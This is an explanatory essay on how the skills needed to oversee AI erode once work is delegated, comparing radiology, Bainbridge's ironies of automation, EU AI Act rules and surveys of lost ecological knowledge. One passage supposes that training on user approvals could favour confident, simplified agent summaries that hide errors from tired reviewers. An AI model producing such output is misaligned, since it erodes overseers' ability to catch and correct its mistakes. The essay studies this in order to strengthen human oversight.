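# How the expertise needed to oversee AI erodes once tasks are delegated

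## What a human overseer must know, and three ways a group can lose it

Human oversight of AI means checking an AI system's work and being able to correct, reject or stop it. Hospitals, companies and governments rely on it as a safeguard against the errors AI systems still make, and from December 2027 European law will require it for many high-risk uses. The safeguard depends on the overseer knowing the field, and people acquire much of that knowledge by doing the work that the AI system takes over. Researchers who studied chemical plants and cockpits described this problem more than forty years ago, and it has returned with AI in medicine, law and programming.

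*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple hospital case. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, marks the suspect regions and gives probability scores. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the marks, looks at the images and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist audits the decisions.

If the tool flags a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, the doctor can look at that spot and judge whether it is blood. If the tool misses a small bleed, nothing on the screen points to it, so the doctor can find it only by reading the whole scan as if the tool were not there. Catching the tool's errors takes evaluation skill, the ability to tell good work from bad even when the errors are not obvious, while reading a scan unaided takes production skill, the ability to do the work without AI. A doctor with modest production skill can catch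 the false alarm, but for the missed bleed the two skills are nearly the same.

In other fields, people can more easily judge work they couldn't produce themselves. Someone who could never write a sorting program can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Li Gan (2026) similarly distinguishes producing a first-pass output from judging whether it is correct, and scores all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, the US database of occupations, by how far each consists of producing. Those scores describe tasks, not people's abilities, and experiments are needed to determine whether evaluation skill depends on production skill. Oversight plainly does require production skill during "handover", when a person takes over from a failing system and has to do the job. Gaube and colleagues rank handover as the least demanding form of effective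 oversight, but it may require the most skill.

### Three routes of loss

Skill decay happens when a person loses a skill through lack of use. A radiologist who once read twenty scans a day but now mostly confirms an AI tool's marks gets slower and misses more.

Failure to learn happens to newcomers, who never acquire a skill their predecessors had at the same stage. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this "never-skilling" and cite a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This one anecdote doesn't show whether the resident lacked the reasoning or just hadn't read the note closely. But the conditions for never-skilling are common. In a survey they cite, 85.5 percent of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research,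 and 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction in AI. They also describe "mis-skilling", a failure to learn that is harder to spot, in which a learner picks up a flawed version of the skill and mistakes it for the real one.

Cohort replacement is the change in a group's average skill as experienced members leave and newcomers take their place. It does no lasting harm if the newcomers catch up, but if they do not, the group can lose a skill even though no member forgets anything.

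Suppose two radiology departments each have ten readers who start with a detection rate of 90 percent, meaning they find 90 percent of the errors in the tool's work. In Department A, all ten readers stay, but each one's rate falls by four percentage points a year from lack of practice. In Department B, readers keep their skills, but each year one veteran retires and is replaced by a newcomer who trained with the tool and whose rate stays at 50 percent.

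| Year | Average detection rate, both departments | Best reader in A | Best reader in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | 54% | 54% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average scores fall at the same rate in A and B, but retesting the same people every year would reveal the decline only in A, because no individual's score drops in B. If B sends its doubtful cases to its best reader, it may notice little change for nine years, until the last veteran retires. Refresher practice could restore the skill of A's readers, but not of B's newcomers, who never acquired it.

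### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In a plant that mostly runs itself, those tasks are mainly watching that the automatic control works, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it does not.

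Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator changes a setting with few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

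Bainbridge made the same case for knowledge. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They mostly forget classroom teaching that comes without practical exercises. She concluded that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. This is her remark that bears most directly on AI, and it describes failure to learn and cohort replacement. Her former expert who has gone rusty at the monitor is a case of skill decay.

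Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance studies have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

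The company installed the control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then it asks the operator to check the system, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have anything to do.

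The paper is mainly an argument supported by a handful of studies, and Bainbridge presented the point about later generations as a concern, not a finding. She also distinguished losing a skill from not knowing the current state of the process. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An expert who takes over without that preparation can get the same feel in half an hour, but that is not enough time to regain a lost skill.

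### The argument applied to AI agents

How much practice an overseer loses depends on the delegated share, the fraction of a task's occurrences that people hand to AI. AI systems can now take on a great deal of work. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article the World Economic Forum published in July 2026, notes that the best system resolved under 5 percent of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test in 2023. Leading systems now resolve well over 90 percent of the problems in the test's human-validated version. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the leading model scores about 94 percent and human experts with PhDs score about 65. These scores measure what AI can do, not how much of anyone's job it has taken over. But the article also cites data from the AI company Anthropic showing that use is concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work, such as software development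 and technical writing, where checking takes expertise.

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and interviewed 53. Some worried about losing the deeper skills needed both to write code and to critique it.

Several papers from 2026 apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that take many steps, such as editing files or running programs, towards a goal with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to approve its actions and judge intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. People tire of this and start approving without looking closely. Over a longer period, they also do less of the searching and reasoning that would keep their judgement sharp.

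Mitchell and colleagues add a potential feedback loop that has no counterpart in a 1983 chemical plant. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of them. It is plausible that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simplified summaries that make the next error harder to catch.

Much of their evidence, however, concerns attention and misplaced trust rather than lost skill. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly points out that a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three cases: an expert may have lost track of what is going on, a reviewer may trust the machine too readily, or a reviewer may no longer be skilled enough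 to catch the error. A break or a better interface might help with the first two, but it won't help with the third.

The distinction also helps in assessing an objection discussed by Mitchell and colleagues, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The objection has some merit for misplaced trust, since people can learn where a tool tends to fail. It is much weaker for skill decay, because getting used to an agent doesn't give anyone practice in the underlying work.

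Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is tired or careless. In their model, an organisation has an automated checker and human reviewers, and decides how much to spend on the reviewers' practice and training. The better the checker, the fewer errors extra human skill prevents while the checker is working, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs spends less on that skill. In one simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent in normal operation, and the organisation then gives its reviewers no routine practice. When the strong checker first fails, the reviewers catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in the organisation with the weak checker.

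These results come from a model, which also shows why an organisation would accept the trade-off. Averaged over normal periods and outages, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does during an outage.

The *oversight paradox* article makes the broadest claim of the group. It asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writing none, loses the ability to sense a strategic omission. It asserts that in many cases today the overseer could no longer do the job without the AI, but it offers no measurements of overseers to support this. In principle, it would not be hard to test overseers by taking the tool away for a day.

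### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Governments have tended to require human oversight of algorithms without checking that people can carry it out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that in 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies requiring such oversight and concluded that people largely cannot perform the functions those policies assign to them.

The European Union's AI Act has three provisions that bear on an overseer's competence, and legislators have weakened the broadest, Article 4 on "AI literacy". It used to require providers and deployers (the organisations that supply AI systems and those that use them) to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new wording, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows alongside the old, they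 must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the Act requires no certificates or standard training. It still advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty of care.

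AI literacy, as the Act uses the term, means knowing how to deploy AI in an informed way and understanding its opportunities and risks. A radiologist can have this knowledge and still lack the skill to spot a bleed on a scan.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build and supply high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Nearly all of this is about the system's design. Article 14 mentions the overseer's own competence only in a rule for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

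Under the general duty in Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the July amendments did not change that sentence.

Only the literacy duty, of these duties, applies at the end of 2026. It has applied since February 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists two start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

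Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI performs the routine work. A hospital might appoint a competent auditor in 2028, but after five years in which the tool has read most of the scans, that auditor may no longer be competent. The Act sets no test or minimum amount of practice that would reveal this.

### Why local ecological knowledge is a useful comparison

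Jacob Sherson, director of the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight" (*The AI Deskilling Paradox*). In Gan's model, the supply of experienced evaluators falls only once the affected newcomers would have become senior. Nobody has been able to test this yet, and nobody will for years, because most trainees who started out with generative AI are still junior.

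Local ecological knowledge is an older kind of expertise whose loss we can examine in hindsight. It is what a community knows about the plants, animals and land it lives with, such as which bark to boil for a fever, where the fish go after heavy rain, and which mushroom to leave alone. People learn it by use and from elders. A child goes out with a grandparent, picks the wrong plant and is corrected. Once the clinic has tablets, the shop has food, and school takes up the hours the child would have spent in the forest, the grandchild never learns it, even though the grandparent may remember everything. When the grandparent dies, the village knows less, just as Department B did when its last veteran retired.

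The main difference is that nobody delegated this knowledge of plants to a machine that returns answers. The comparison is still useful because researchers have for decades asked villagers of different ages to name plants and describe their uses, and in some places have returned years later to ask again.

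## Surveys that measured the loss of ecological knowledge

The most straightforward way to measure how fast a community loses knowledge is to return and ask the same questions again, but few researchers have managed it. Most have visited once and compared old people with young people, or asked children about their parents. This takes far less time, but the results are much easier to misread.

### Communities surveyed twice

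Some of the best figures come from the Tsimane', who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. *Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society* (2013) compares the uses of wild plants that Tsimane' adults reported in 2000 and in 2009, using data from 1,151 people. The number of reported uses fell by 9 percent among women, the smallest fall in any group, and by 26 percent among people living close to towns, the largest.

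The averages from two rounds of interviews will differ even if nothing has changed, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation to check whether chance could explain the fall. A computer generates thousands of artificial datasets in which the two years differ only by chance, for example by shuffling which interviews belong to which year. If almost none of them shows a fall as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. The Tsimane' results passed this test. But the simulation can't detect a difference in how researchers ran the two surveys. If the interviewers in 2009 had been in more of a hurry, people would have listed fewer uses, and the resulting fall could still have passed the test.

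The declines work out at about 1 to 3 percent a year. If the same proportion of the remaining knowledge disappears every year, the loss can be expressed as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the knowledge to go. Women reported 91 percent as many uses after nine years, so their half-life is 9 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.91), or about 66 years, which is roughly a lifetime. People near towns reported 74 percent as many, which gives about 21 years, less than a generation.

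The constant proportional rate is an assumption that nine years of data can't confirm. If people instead lost the same number of uses every year, half would be gone after about 50 years among women and about 17 years near towns. The loss might also slow once people know only the most useful plants. Neither survey could measure any knowledge lost before 2000. *Modernization and culture loss*, by Rubio Jovel, Undurraga and colleagues, reports that Protestant missionaries settled permanently among the Tsimane' around 1950, and that roads and highland farmers soon followed.

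The causes of these declines are also somewhat uncertain. A person who still knows a remedy but no longer thinks it worth mentioning will report one fewer use. The averages don't separate forgetting from the replacement of older generations by younger ones who never learned as much.

The measured loss also depends on the subject. A companion study of 651 Tsimane' men compared generations and found that knowledge of medicinal plants and wild foods was the most vulnerable. Knowledge of canoe building and firewood had stayed about constant, and knowledge of house building had, if anything, risen slightly. The falls of 9 and 26 percent concern wild plants, so they don't represent everything the Tsimane' know about making a living from the forest.

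In the early 1980s, the botanist Elsa Maria Cappelletti and collaborators surveyed the Mòcheni Valley in the Italian Alps, where people speak a variety of Bavarian German called Mòcheno. They recorded 23 genera of wild plants that villagers used as herbal remedies. *When minority language persistence is not enough* (Ullah, Alrhmoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 people still used, or remembered using, eight genera. Interviewees recalled others, such as gentian, only as plants their grandparents had used.

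The same arithmetic gives a half-life of about 28 years, which is between the two Tsimane' figures. The agreement means little, because the two projects counted different things. The Alpine project counted the plants on a list compiled from everyone's answers, and a plant stays on such a list as long as one person mentions it.

The 2025 list also comes from only 18 interviews, and a larger group would have named some plants that these people did not mention. Ullah and colleagues warn that the two surveys differed in sampling and focus, and they treat the result as a general trend, not an exact rate. However, the researchers deliberately sought out people with experience of farming or foraging, and their average age was 68. If these people can name only a third of the old list, their grandchildren are unlikely to name more. The paper is less clear about which plants are still used, since it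 describes yarrow and wormwood in one place as key ingredients of today's herbal teas and in another as herbs people no longer gather.

Villagers also agreed less about what each plant was for. The usual measure of agreement is the informant consensus factor, which is 1 if everyone who mentions a remedy for a cough, for example, names the same plant, and 0 if they all name different plants. For medicinal uses, it fell from 0.81 to 0.58. But the measure also tends to fall when there are fewer reports per plant, so a difference in the number of interviews could explain part of the drop.

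Among neighbouring Ladin speakers, about 42 percent of the plants and mushrooms recorded in the 1980s were no longer in active use. People there still routinely pick mushrooms and wild fruit. Herbal remedies have declined most, as they did among the Tsimane'.

Of the repeat surveys, one from southern Yemen comes closest to showing how knowledge is lost. *Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* (Al-Fatimi, 2021) reports on interviews about wild foods in 1988–1992 and 2014–2016. In the first period, people of all ages, including children, knew about the same amount. In the second, knowledge had stayed very stable among people over 60, especially women in isolated villages, but many young people could not remember plant names or mixed them up. They hardly knew the less common plants, such as a climber with an edible tuber that few people had mentioned even in the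 first survey.

Children had once known as much as their elders, so the later gap is hard to attribute to youth. Anyone over 60 in 2015 was already an adult in 1990, so the elders seem to have kept their knowledge over that period while the newcomers never acquired it. This is a failure to learn, with little sign of skill decay, as in the radiology department whose veterans kept their skills until they retired.

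Al-Fatimi gives no scores for either age group at either date, so the size of the gap is unknown. One person conducted all the interviews, which keeps the method similar but makes the comparison depend on that person's judgement. The young still had some ecological knowledge, since children over 12 knew where and when to find the fruits and sweet flowers they liked to eat.

### Students and their parents in Papua New Guinea

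Where no earlier survey exists, researchers can estimate the loss by asking about two generations at once. Kik, Adamec and colleagues (2021), in *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, surveyed 6,190 secondary-school students who together spoke 392 indigenous languages, nearly half of the country's total. The students rated their own and their parents' command of an indigenous language on a four-point scale. By their account, 90.8 percent of the parents were fluent, compared with 57.7 percent of the students.

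Both figures come from ratings by the students. A teenager who speaks haltingly may rate a parent as fluent when a grandparent would not, in which case the real drop is larger than the reported one. The researchers tested the students by asking them to name 24 body parts from photographs, but did not test the parents.

Secondary-school students are also an unusual group, since only about 15 percent of young people in Papua New Guinea attend secondary school. In the sample, 35 percent came from towns and cities, against 13 percent of the general population, and the students' parents had more education than most. Kik and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate fluency among all 18- to 20-year-olds, adjusting for where they live and for their parents' education and work. The estimate was 73.5 percent, which roughly halves the drop between generations, from about 33 percentage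 points among the students to about 17 in the whole age group. This estimate depends on the model's adjustments, whereas the students' figure of 57.7 percent comes directly from their questionnaire answers.

The model also projects that 26 percent of students and 52 percent of all 18- to 20-year-olds will be fluent in the next generation. These projections depend on further guesses, such as how many couples will have different first languages. A falling share need not mean fewer speakers. The country's population almost doubled between 1990 and the time of the survey, so most of its languages probably gained fluent speakers.

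Students in the study also took two tests of their knowledge of nature. One was on birds, and in the other they listed up to ten plants with their traditional uses. On average, students could name about three and a half plants in an indigenous language. Only 64 percent could name the cassowary, a large flightless bird of great cultural importance, in such a language.

Kik and colleagues found that students who spoke their language poorly also knew fewer birds and plant uses. They argue that language skills have declined since the parents' generation, so ecological knowledge must have declined too. This evidence is indirect because they did not test the parents' ecological knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the tests themselves may explain part of the link, because naming a species in a language is partly a language test.

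Losing a language may well take plant knowledge with it, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that keeping the language does not guarantee that the knowledge survives. The Mòcheno speakers kept their language and still lost most of their herbal remedies, so a survey of their language alone would have missed the loss. Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where small children still learn the Aboriginal language Kune, fits the Papuan argument better. Si (2020), in *Patterns in the transmission of traditional ecological knowledge*, asked Kune speakers to identify common plants and birds. Age was only weakly related to how well they named plants and not clearly related to how well they named birds.

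In the Papua New Guinea survey, when students could not name any plant in an indigenous language, they answered in English or in Tok Pisin, the English-based creole that most of their families spoke at home. Of the plant uses they gave in indigenous languages, 53 percent were medicinal, and the rest included house building, ceremonies and sorcery. In Tok Pisin and English, 80 percent were medicinal. On a standard index of diversity, the indigenous-language answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about four kinds of use, compared with about two for the answers in Tok Pisin and English.

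The medicinal plants that students named in Tok Pisin and English were also more alike. Ten species dominated these answers, and only two of them are native to Papua New Guinea. The others included papaya, citrus fruits and aloe vera, which people use as remedies in much of the world. A student from the coast and one from the highlands, whose grandparents would have relied on different forests, might now give the same answer. Counting the medicinal plants each student could list would not reveal this, because aloe vera would count the same as a tree that people in only one valley know how to use.

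### Why a gap between old and young does not prove loss

Most studies of local ecological knowledge compare people of different ages on a single visit, without an earlier survey or any information about parents. For example, *Ethnobotanical study of wild edible plants among Oromo communities in Aseko District*, published in August 2026, reports that people over 50 in this part of Ethiopia named a median of five wild food plants, while people under 35 named a median of two. The paper takes this as a sign that less knowledge is reaching the young.

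That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if nothing were being lost. If people keep learning about plants all their lives, a typical 30-year-old who names two plants today will name five at 55, and the 30-year-olds of that time will name two. If the young have stopped learning, the same 30-year-old will still name two at 55, and nobody will name five once the present elders die. Researchers would have to wait 25 years to see the difference.

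In a single survey, a person's age and year of birth always add up to the year of the survey or the year before, so researchers can't find people who differ in one but not the other. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of age and generation unless the researcher assumes something about how one of them affects the answers.

Rubio Jovel and colleagues openly assumed that people's values hardly change after they reach adulthood, so differences between people born in different decades should reflect their generation. In 2007 they asked 547 Tsimane' eight questions about cultural values, such as whether they preferred marriage between cross-cousins (the children of a brother and a sister). They found no significant trend in values among people born between 1911 and 1980, and no difference between those who grew up before the missionaries arrived and those who grew up after. The assumption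 is reasonable for values but riskier for plant knowledge, since an adult can learn a new remedy at any age, so the result does not contradict the fall in reported plant uses among the same people.

*Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* (Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 84 studies that compared plant knowledge between age groups. In 57 percent of the studies, the researchers expressed concern about cultural erosion or lost knowledge. Hanazaki and colleagues caution that a gap between age groups does not necessarily mean knowledge is being lost, because older people have had more time to learn. They add that old and young may have grown up in different landscapes. If a forest has disappeared, a young person's ignorance of its trees is little evidence of whether elders are still willing to teach.

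This second point leads to fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly's idea of the shifting baseline. He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later changes from there. A stock can therefore shrink for a century while every generation sees only a moderate decline. The same can happen with knowledge, since someone who grew up where people used eight herbs will not notice that the other fifteen are missing.

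Hanazaki and colleagues report evidence of a shifting baseline in 54 percent of the studies, but their test is loose. They counted a study if younger people knew less and either its researchers or local people mentioned, often only in passing, that a plant or other resource was becoming scarce. Such a study shows only that the two changes happened together. To show that a baseline had shifted, researchers would need to ask people of different ages what they consider a normal amount of forest, or a normal number of plants to know, and compare the answers with records.

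Scarcity does not explain every loss either. One of the reviewed studies covered a well-preserved part of the Italian Apennines, where none of the plants with recorded uses had disappeared, but fewer than a quarter of those uses were still part of people's lives.

The shifting baseline affects researchers as well as villagers. Researchers tend to measure change from the first good survey of a place, even if it took place long after the decline began. For the Tsimane', that starting point is 2000.

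### Age curves in four Jotï communities

A survey that visits each community only once is more informative if it compares communities that have changed by different amounts. If young people know less than their elders only where life has changed most, it is less convincing to explain the gap by saying that the young have had less time to learn. The anthropologist Stanford Zent describes such a comparison in a chapter of UNESCO's *Learning & Knowing in Indigenous Societies Today* (2009).

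The Jotï are hunter-gatherers in the mountain forests of southern Venezuela who had no contact with Western society until missionaries reached them in 1969. Missions opened at Caño Iguana in 1971 and on the Río Kayamá in 1983, and more than half of the Jotï gradually settled there, while others stayed independent. Between 1996 and 1999, Zent and a colleague marked out a hectare of forest near each of four communities, two at missions and two independent. They walked 169 people through these plots one at a time and asked each person to name, classify and give the uses of every marked tree and vine.

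The researchers had no answer key, so they scored people by cultural consensus analysis. This method treats the answers that informants tend to agree on as probably correct, and scores each person by how closely their answers match the shared pattern. The researchers also recorded where people spent their time.

| Community | People tested | Setting | Time spent in forest | Knowledge of trees by age |
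|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caño Mosquito | 24 | Independent, familiar forest | 53% | No significant difference between young and old |
| Caño Majagua | 20 | Independent, recently moved to unfamiliar forest | 45% | Rises until about age 20, then level |
| Caño Iguana | 62 | Mission, familiar forest | 31% | Rises until about age 20, then level |
| Río Kayamá | 63 | Mission, unfamiliar forest and savanna | 23% | Rises until about age 20, then level |

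At Mosquito, the young already knew about as much as the adults, which suggests that Jotï children who spend enough time in the forest learn the trees early. Without that comparison, the curve at Iguana would look like ordinary learning, with children picking up tree names until they are grown. Zent therefore interprets the rising curves at the missions as "delearning", meaning that young people are failing to learn what their elders knew at the same age.

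The people of Majagua were independent and spent almost as much time in the forest as those at Mosquito, but their young people lagged behind their elders too. Zent attributes this to the community's recent move to a lower-lying forest with less familiar plants. This is plausible, but it means that time in the forest can't fully explain the differences between communities. Mosquito also had only 24 participants, so a moderate gap between young and old there could have gone undetected.

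It is unclear whether the mission children were learning late or would never learn. People in their early twenties at Iguana, who were born around the time the mission opened, scored about as well as their elders. If they had grown up at the mission, they must have caught up. But families moved there gradually, so some of them may have spent their childhood in the forest. Testing the same children again ten years later would have shown whether they caught up.

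Learning about plants late may have a disadvantage of its own, because plant knowledge is cumulative. A Jotï expert can identify most trees from ten or twenty metres away by their general appearance, and if that fails, checks the bark, the smell of the sap and then the leaves. People often describe one species by comparing it with another, saying for instance that its fruit is the same size and shape as another tree's, so someone who has learned few trees has less to compare a new one with.

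Scoring people by how well their answers match the consensus works well for common knowledge, but it can underrate experts, as the results for medicinal plants suggest. At the missions, older adults appeared to lose competence as they aged. Zent attributes this to their knowledge of rare remedies, which made their answers match the consensus less well. When the researchers instead counted how many medicinal plants each person could list, older people at the missions outscored the young. At the independent communities, where Western medicines were not readily available, younger people knew about as much of the shared medicinal knowledge as their elders.

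### The Chácobo and the missing decline

The Chácobo, another people of the Bolivian Amazon, illustrate the opposite danger, that researchers see a loss because they expect one. About a thousand Chácobo live in the department of Beni. They spent decades under missionary influence, and earlier reports described their traditions as disappearing. In *Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight*, Paniagua Zambrana, Bussmann and colleagues (2017) began with the hypothesis that the Chácobo now used plants mainly to earn money and had almost given up traditional medicines, household tools and crop varieties.

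The researchers worried that foreign interviewers might get incomplete answers, so they trained Chácobo people to conduct the interviews. After a two-week workshop, ten local interviewers questioned 301 people, nearly the entire adult population, at home and mostly in their own language. They recorded 331 useful plant species. People still widely grew the traditional crop varieties, and younger people were recovering some areas of knowledge. The researchers rejected their hypothesis and reported no general decline from older to younger adults.

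A later paper on the same people, *Research methods leading to a perception of knowledge loss* (2018), attributes the apparent decline to the methods of earlier studies and the backgrounds of their interviewers. One major study from the 1980s, for example, relied on the plants in a single hectare of forest, so it didn't record what people knew about other plants.

This is good evidence against the claim that traditional knowledge had nearly vanished. It is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because no earlier survey was as thorough. If the Chácobo had known 400 useful species in 1970, the 331 listed in 2015 would represent a substantial loss that nobody could detect.

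The overall count also leaves out some of the loss. Most Chácobo could name the traditional tools and utensils, but only the older generation could still make them. Many younger people knew the names and uses of medicinal plants but were often unsure how to identify them. A young person who lists a fever remedy from memory in an interview at home is counted as knowing it, even if they would not recognize the plant in the forest. The Jotï had to identify living trees, which is a harder test and closer to what a person needs to do when someone is ill.

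### What each kind of survey can show

Of these designs, only a repeat survey measures the rate of loss directly, and only if the second team asks the same questions in the same way. The Yemen survey is the most informative about who lost the knowledge, despite its lack of numbers, because it recorded what children knew the first time. Published scores by age would also have shown how much less each new generation was learning.

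Asking about parents and children together gives a result sooner, but the answers about parents are second-hand. Comparing age groups on a single visit can't show whether younger people know less because knowledge is being lost or because they are still learning, unless researchers have another comparison. Zent used a community whose way of life had changed less. None of these approaches isolates skill decay. To do that, researchers would have to retest the same adults and check whether those who had stopped using the plants had forgotten more than those who still used them.

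Rubio Jovel and colleagues raise two further problems that better testing would not solve. The first is that communities partly choose how much contact they have with outsiders. Some moved towards the towns and others retreated into the forest, and the families who moved closer to towns may already have cared less about the old knowledge. The 26 percent fall near Tsimane' towns may therefore reflect who lives there as well as the effect of living there. The second problem is survivorship bias, because no survey includes the Amazonian societies that epidemics and enslavement destroyed entirely.

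## Reviews of many communities: why knowledge was lost or kept

A survey of one village can show that people know fewer plants than their grandparents did, but rarely why. The road, school, clinic and shop often arrive within a few years of each other, and families who use one tend to use the others, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing many communities should help, because the combination of changes varies from place to place. Two large reviews have tried this, and both depend heavily on what the original researchers chose to record.

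### Ninety-two papers, mostly reporting loss

*Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* (Aswani, Lemahieu and Sauer, 2018) reviewed 92 papers from 50 countries, published between 1992 and 2016. Of these, 77 percent reported a loss of local ecological knowledge. About one in seven reported that knowledge had persisted or changed without loss, and most of the rest were ambiguous. Only five papers had data from the same place at two dates.

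The most common explanation, given in 45 percent of the papers, was a generation gap, with elders knowing more. But this gap is more the thing to be explained than a cause, and it may not reflect a loss at all. Among the possible causes, modernisation (new technology, town life, modern health services) appeared in 40 percent of the papers, market integration in 36 percent, formal schooling in 32 percent and globalisation in 29 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers list several causes. They measure how often researchers named a cause, which is much easier than testing its effect.

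The 77 percent figure needs similar caution, because it is the share of papers about change that describe loss, and the share of communities losing knowledge could be a good deal lower. Aswani and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus for words such as "loss", "erosion", "dilution" and "acculturation", and also for "persistence", "maintenance" and "increase". These terms lean somewhat towards loss, but the bigger problem is that the review included only papers that reported a trend. A botanist who lists 200 useful plants in a village where little has changed has no reason to mention a trend, so that village is missing from the count. Some of the 92 papers also suggested a trend without tying it to their data. Aswani and colleagues removed these only for a later analysis of which causes occur together, which used 75 papers.

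The review also contains a global forecast. Two of the repeat studies found annual losses of 2.2 percent for plant uses among the Tsimane' and 1.9 percent for fish names in the western Solomon Islands. Aswani and colleagues extend a rate of 2 percent in a straight line and conclude that today's ecological knowledge would be "entirely transformed" by 2066. They concede that two studies can't represent the world. The forecast also assumes that communities lose 2 percent of the original knowledge each year. If they instead lost 2 percent of what remained, they would still have 36 percent after 50 years. The Solomon Islands figure also leaves out newly invented names.

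### Recurring sequences in 473 cases

Fang and Lee (2026), in *Local ecological knowledge systems worldwide follow distinct pathways of change*, assembled five times as many cases and asked in what order the changes happen. They split each community's knowledge into six dimensions: what people know, what they do with it, how they manage land and animals, their values, their cultural identity and their worldview. They recorded whether the original study described each dimension as conserved or interrupted, and the first four could also be recorded as degraded.

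They then coded each study's account of events as a sequence, using a list of 39 factors. Thirty-three factors threaten knowledge, including out-migration, formal schooling, language loss and a decline in social interaction. The other six help preserve it: isolation, shared norms, ingrained habit, continued dependence on the knowledge, support from institutions and action by the community itself.

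Sequential rule mining searches such data for combinations that repeatedly lead to the same outcome. Suppose 40 of the coded sequences contain out-migration followed by less social contact, and 32 of those end in degraded knowledge. The rule "out-migration and less contact, then degradation" then holds 80 percent of the time. Fang and Lee kept a rule only if it held at least 70 percent of the time and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval was at least 50 percent. This rule would pass. If only five sequences had the pattern and four of them ended in degradation, the rule would still hold 80 percent of the time, but the lower end of its interval would be below 50 percent, so Fang and Lee would have dropped it.

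The rules they found differ between dimensions, so a community's plant names and its worldview erode by different steps, although the same large outside events influence both. *Decoding the complex processes of local ecological knowledge loss or retention worldwide* (Fang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same research, describes two broad courses. In one, top-down government, market integration or a demand that local knowledge be scientifically validated speeds up the loss. In the other, a community responds to the pressure by reorganising its practices, reviving its customs or mixing old knowledge with new, and keeps more of what it knew. The abstract presents these as general tendencies and gives no frequencies.

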